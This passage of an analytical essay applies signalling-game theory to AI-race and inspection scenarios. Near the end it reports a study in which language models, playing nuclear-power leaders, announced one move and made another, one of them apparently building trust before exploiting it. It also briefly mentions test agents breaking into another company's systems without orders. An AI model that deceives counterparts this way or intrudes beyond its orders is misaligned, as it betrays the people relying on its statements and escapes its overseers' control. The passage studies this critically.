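Economists have tried to narrow the choice by ruling out equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs. The best-known such rule is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Under this criterion, an observer who sees an unexpected act should give no weight to any type that would lose by the act even with the best possible response, provided that some other type could gain.

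An aggressive laboratory gets 0 in the pooling outcome and at best −4 if it invites inspectors, so it would never invite them. A restrained laboratory could raise its payoff from 0 to 6 by inviting them. The rival should therefore conclude that any laboratory inviting inspectors is restrained, and trust it. Restrained laboratories will then invite inspectors, and the pooling outcome no longer holds.

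The criterion assumes that the rival knows how much each type would lose from inspections and believes that the laboratory acted on purpose. It also assumes that the laboratory expects the rival to reason this way. A government that has just seen a laboratory do something strange may think that a mistake, or a trick it hasn't understood, is the more likely explanation.

The criterion can also fail to select a single outcome. If the rival's initial belief is 60% instead of 40%, it will trust a laboratory that does nothing unusual. Both types can then get 10 without inspections, which is more than either could gain by inviting them. The criterion therefore rules out neither this pooling outcome nor the separating outcome, which is still an equilibrium.

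### When players start from different beliefs

Most signalling models assume that both sides share prior beliefs and that each knows this. Yarhi-Milo notes that international-relations scholars have disputed this assumption in models of bargaining before wars.

In the inspection game, suppose the rival initially sees a 40% chance that the laboratory is restrained, but a restrained laboratory thinks the rival's estimate is 60%. The laboratory expects to be trusted anyway, so it sends no invitation to inspect. The rival expects any restrained laboratory to send one, so it takes the silence as proof of aggression and races. Both sides know the payoffs and reason correctly, but they disagree about how suspicious the rival was at the start.

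A laboratory could ask how suspicious its rival is, but a rival that wants inspections has reason to exaggerate. The players would therefore have to solve this signalling problem before they could start on the original one.

### When the payoffs are wrong

If an aggressive laboratory could move its hidden project to an undeclared site, inspections might reduce its payoff by 6 instead of 14. It would then gain 4 by inviting inspectors and being trusted. A rival that still believed the figure was 14 would trust the laboratory and be deceived, because its equilibrium reasoning, though correct, would be based on the wrong payoffs.

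The AI race is a different game under different assumed payoffs. In the full model from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win, more slowly but safely. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states, where C is again the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| Assumptions | Racing is the only stable outcome | Pausing together and racing are both stable | Pausing is the only stable outcome |
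|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, with C at 5, each state needs to trust the other. With more uncertainty about the technology, each should pause whatever the other does. Nobody has measured either number well enough to tell these situations apart.

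The game changes again when one state has a lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3, twice the boost that a state gets by racing instead of pausing. Under the assumptions in the top row, the leader should always pause, while the laggard should race if C is below 3.9.

### People are more honest than the theory predicts

Laboratory experiments avoid some of this difficulty, because the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and tells everyone the rules. If players still don't behave as predicted, wrong payoffs are a less likely explanation, although players may care about things other than money.

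Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang tested the model of biased speakers in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). A sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the action was higher than it by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the session.

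In theory, the sender can reveal the exact number when the bias is 0.5. With a bias of 4, the receiver can learn nothing from the message and should always choose 5. Cai and Wang found that people communicated less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But senders told the truth more often than predicted, and receivers relied more on the messages. Average earnings were nevertheless close to those in the most informative equilibrium.

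Level-k reasoning is one explanation. It assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exploits a trusting receiver, and a level-1 receiver corrects for such a sender. With a bias of 4, this produces a surprisingly useful conversation:

| True number | What a level-1 sender says | What a level-1 receiver chooses |
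|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5, 7 or 9 | 9 | 7 |

The sender is lying unless the number is 9, but a receiver who knows how far ahead the sender thinks can recover much of the truth. In equilibrium, the sender would foresee this correction and exaggerate differently, and the receiver would adjust again, until the messages meant nothing. Real people seem to stop adjusting before that point, and a dislike of lying could also explain some of their honesty.

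Vincent Crawford, who helped to develop the original theory, applied this kind of thinking to deception in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003). He began with the Allies' decision in 1944 to feign an attack on Calais and land in Normandy. If both sides were perfectly rational and known to be so, the enemy would ignore a feint that took no resources to stage. Crawford added players who follow simple rules, such as believing what they are told. In some versions of his model, rational players exploit the simpler ones without being fooled themselves, while in others the rational players' behaviour protects everyone from exploitation.

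Level-k reasoning also weakens the argument that silence reveals weakness. In the earlier example, investors who stop after one round of reasoning rate a silent laboratory at 25 out of 100. A laboratory at 20 can then stay silent and look better than it is.

The experiments show that equilibrium predictions can be wrong about how much information passes between people, even when the rules and monetary rewards are clear. This does not mean that governments will also be more honest than the theory predicts, because participants in an experiment play for small sums and have no history of mistrust.

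### Governments with no single preference

A payoff table gives each player one set of preferences, but a government contains people who disagree. Suppose it has three equally powerful factions:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Race | Limited deal | Pause |
| Diplomats | Limited deal | Pause | Race |
| Opponents of half-measures | Pause | Race | Limited deal |

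One majority within the government prefers racing to a limited deal, another prefers a limited deal to a pause, and a third prefers a pause to racing. The government's choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers the options. A rival that took the choice as evidence of the government's type would mistake the effect of that order for an intention.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that an American administration is also trying to keep power in a four-year election cycle, which may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Elections can also replace the people who made a promise, as in the type shift problem.

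### Players and moves that nobody listed

Models also fix who is playing and what they can do. In the inspection game, suppose a third developer appears and keeps racing whatever the other two do. The original rival's trust might then be worth only 3 to a restrained laboratory, less than the 4 it loses by allowing inspections. The laboratory would stop inviting inspectors, and the rival could no longer infer aggression from the lack of an invitation.

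Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They also suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development but spends more on safety. Their model ends the contest when one state builds superintelligence, but in reality the loser might keep going and cause a catastrophe of its own.

New moves can be harder to foresee than new players. Few models of competition between laboratories in 2025 would have included the possibility that one company's test agents would break into another's systems without orders. A modeller can add such a move afterwards, but the players had to respond before anyone had analysed it.

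### Reagan and Weinberger read the same withdrawal

Signalling models usually assume that observers notice a costly act and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Yarhi-Milo (2013) examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out what evidence observers used. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

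She compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. They might look at its costly actions, such as leaving a war or signing an arms treaty, or at changes in its military strength. Or, as she proposed, they might pay selective attention, with leaders relying on their own theories and vivid personal impressions while intelligence agencies rely on counts of the weapons they are used to tracking.

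Her explanation fitted the cases best. Carter and his advisers hardly ever cited the Soviet military build-up as evidence of Soviet intentions, while the intelligence agencies cited it constantly. The agencies that thought the Soviets were stronger also expected them to be more aggressive.

Leaders disagreed with each other too. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and felt personally betrayed. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, considered the invasion an "aberration" and thought its motives were mainly defensive. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had already decided by early 1979 that the Soviets had an expansionist plan.

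Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union sent signals in the opposite direction. In 1987 it accepted a treaty that required it to give up more medium-range missiles than the United States, and in 1988 it began to withdraw from Afghanistan. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, concluded that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, wrote in 1990 that neither act meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". American intelligence agencies thought the treaty left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact.

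Gorbachev also impressed Reagan with acts that required little sacrifice. The two men met at four summits, and Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a friend. When the Soviet Union gave some of the people on Reagan's private lists permission to leave, he counted this among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow.

These cases are good evidence that observers pay attention to different things, but weaker evidence that anyone broke Bayes' rule. Suppose Reagan and Weinberger both followed the rule, and each began by seeing a 10% chance that Soviet aims had become peaceful. If Reagan thought a peaceful Soviet Union was six times as likely to leave Afghanistan as an aggressive one, the withdrawal would have raised his estimate to 40%. If Weinberger thought an aggressive but exhausted Soviet Union was just as likely to leave as a peaceful one, his estimate would have stayed at 10%.

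Yarhi-Milo explains that the test is whether people with the same prior beliefs and uncertainty react alike. Weinberger was more hawkish than Reagan from the start, so comparing them can't settle the question. Much of Weinberger's private record is also still classified, so she had to rely on his memoirs and interviews. She doesn't judge which observers read Soviet intentions correctly.

The sender has to choose an act that an aggressive state would avoid and that the particular observer will notice and interpret that way. The standard conditions for a costly signal leave out this second requirement. An AI laboratory might persuade a president with a frank answer at a private meeting, but might have to switch off chips to persuade his intelligence agencies.

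Senders may not reason as the models assume either. Quek observes that policymakers rarely cite sunk-cost logic as their reason for sending a costly signal, and that findings conflict on how well such signals work.

### Language models that announce one move and make another

AI systems may eventually advise the people who send and read these signals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven crisis scenarios.

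On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each option a hidden score from −95 to 1,000. He counted an action as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

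| Model | Matched its announcement | Went further than announced | Did less than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its mid-level actions did so only 27% of the time and its high-level actions 40%. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

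The scoring makes that interpretation less certain. Most low-level options are close together, so a model could announce a formal diplomatic protest (3 points), send troops across a border (50 points) and still count as honest. Among the nuclear options, moving up a single step usually counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to have sorted the moves by the action taken, and a very aggressive action is more likely to go further than the model announced than to fall short of it.

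Accidents also make the results harder to interpret, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In one prominent example, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an action worth 725 points, but an accident raised it to 1,000, which was the listed result.

The rules also limited the effect of lying. According to the paper's detailed account, a model saw its rival's announcement only on the following turn, after both had acted, so a false announcement couldn't mislead the rival about the move it accompanied. It could still affect the announcer's reputation. The paper contradicts this account elsewhere, where it describes announcements as communication within a turn.

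The models' predictions are a more direct test of equilibrium, because players in equilibrium should not make systematic errors about each other. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude's average error was close to zero. At least two of the models therefore seem to have lacked the accurate expectations that equilibrium requires.

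GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to classify. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it used nuclear weapons. Payne treats this as a change in the model's character under pressure. But when the last turn decides everything, a good reputation can't help a player afterward, so a rational player should also become more aggressive. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the storyline.

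He adds that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. The results are a reason to test an AI adviser in several kinds of crisis before trusting it, but they provide little evidence about how human leaders signal.

### What modellers can fairly claim

Modellers have a good answer to many of these criticisms. A model can isolate one mechanism, such as the fear of being the only side to pause, without forecasting what anyone will do. Roussel and colleagues write that their framework identifies stable outcomes but doesn't predict which strategy a rival will choose. They also warn that adding realism can make a model harder to understand and narrow its use.

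This defence works better for the model than for their conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. If two level states raised C from 1 to 5 under the assumptions in the top row of the earlier table, pausing together would become stable, but racing would be stable too. Forecasting a moratorium would therefore require evidence that each state expected the other to pause.

Some results in signalling theory need much weaker assumptions. For example, an act that every type is equally likely to perform reveals nothing about the actor's type, even if the players are not in equilibrium.

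The finding that sunk costs can't reassure a rival is nearly as robust. It requires only that an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, that both expect the same response from the rival, and that neither pays more than that response is worth to it.

A signal that would hurt an aggressive sender even if everyone believed it is informative even without a shared equilibrium. Suppose 5% of aggressive laboratories invite inspectors by mistake, and only 50% of restrained laboratories invite them, because the rest fear that their rival will suspect a trick. An invitation is then ten times as likely from a restrained laboratory as from an aggressive one. A rival that starts with a 40% estimate that the laboratory is restrained should raise it to 87% after an invitation. Without an invitation, the estimate should fall only to 26%, whereas it would fall to zero in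 the exact separating equilibrium.

The general link between shared interests and believable talk also holds, since Cai and Wang found it even among people who were more honest than the theory allows. Precise thresholds are much less reliable, because a small error in a payoff or a prior can move them a long way. Conclusions that depend on many steps of reasoning, such as the claim that only the weakest laboratory would stay silent, are also much less reliable. Baliga and Sjöström's hopeful result about arms races depends on both governments expecting the equilibrium in which talk works.
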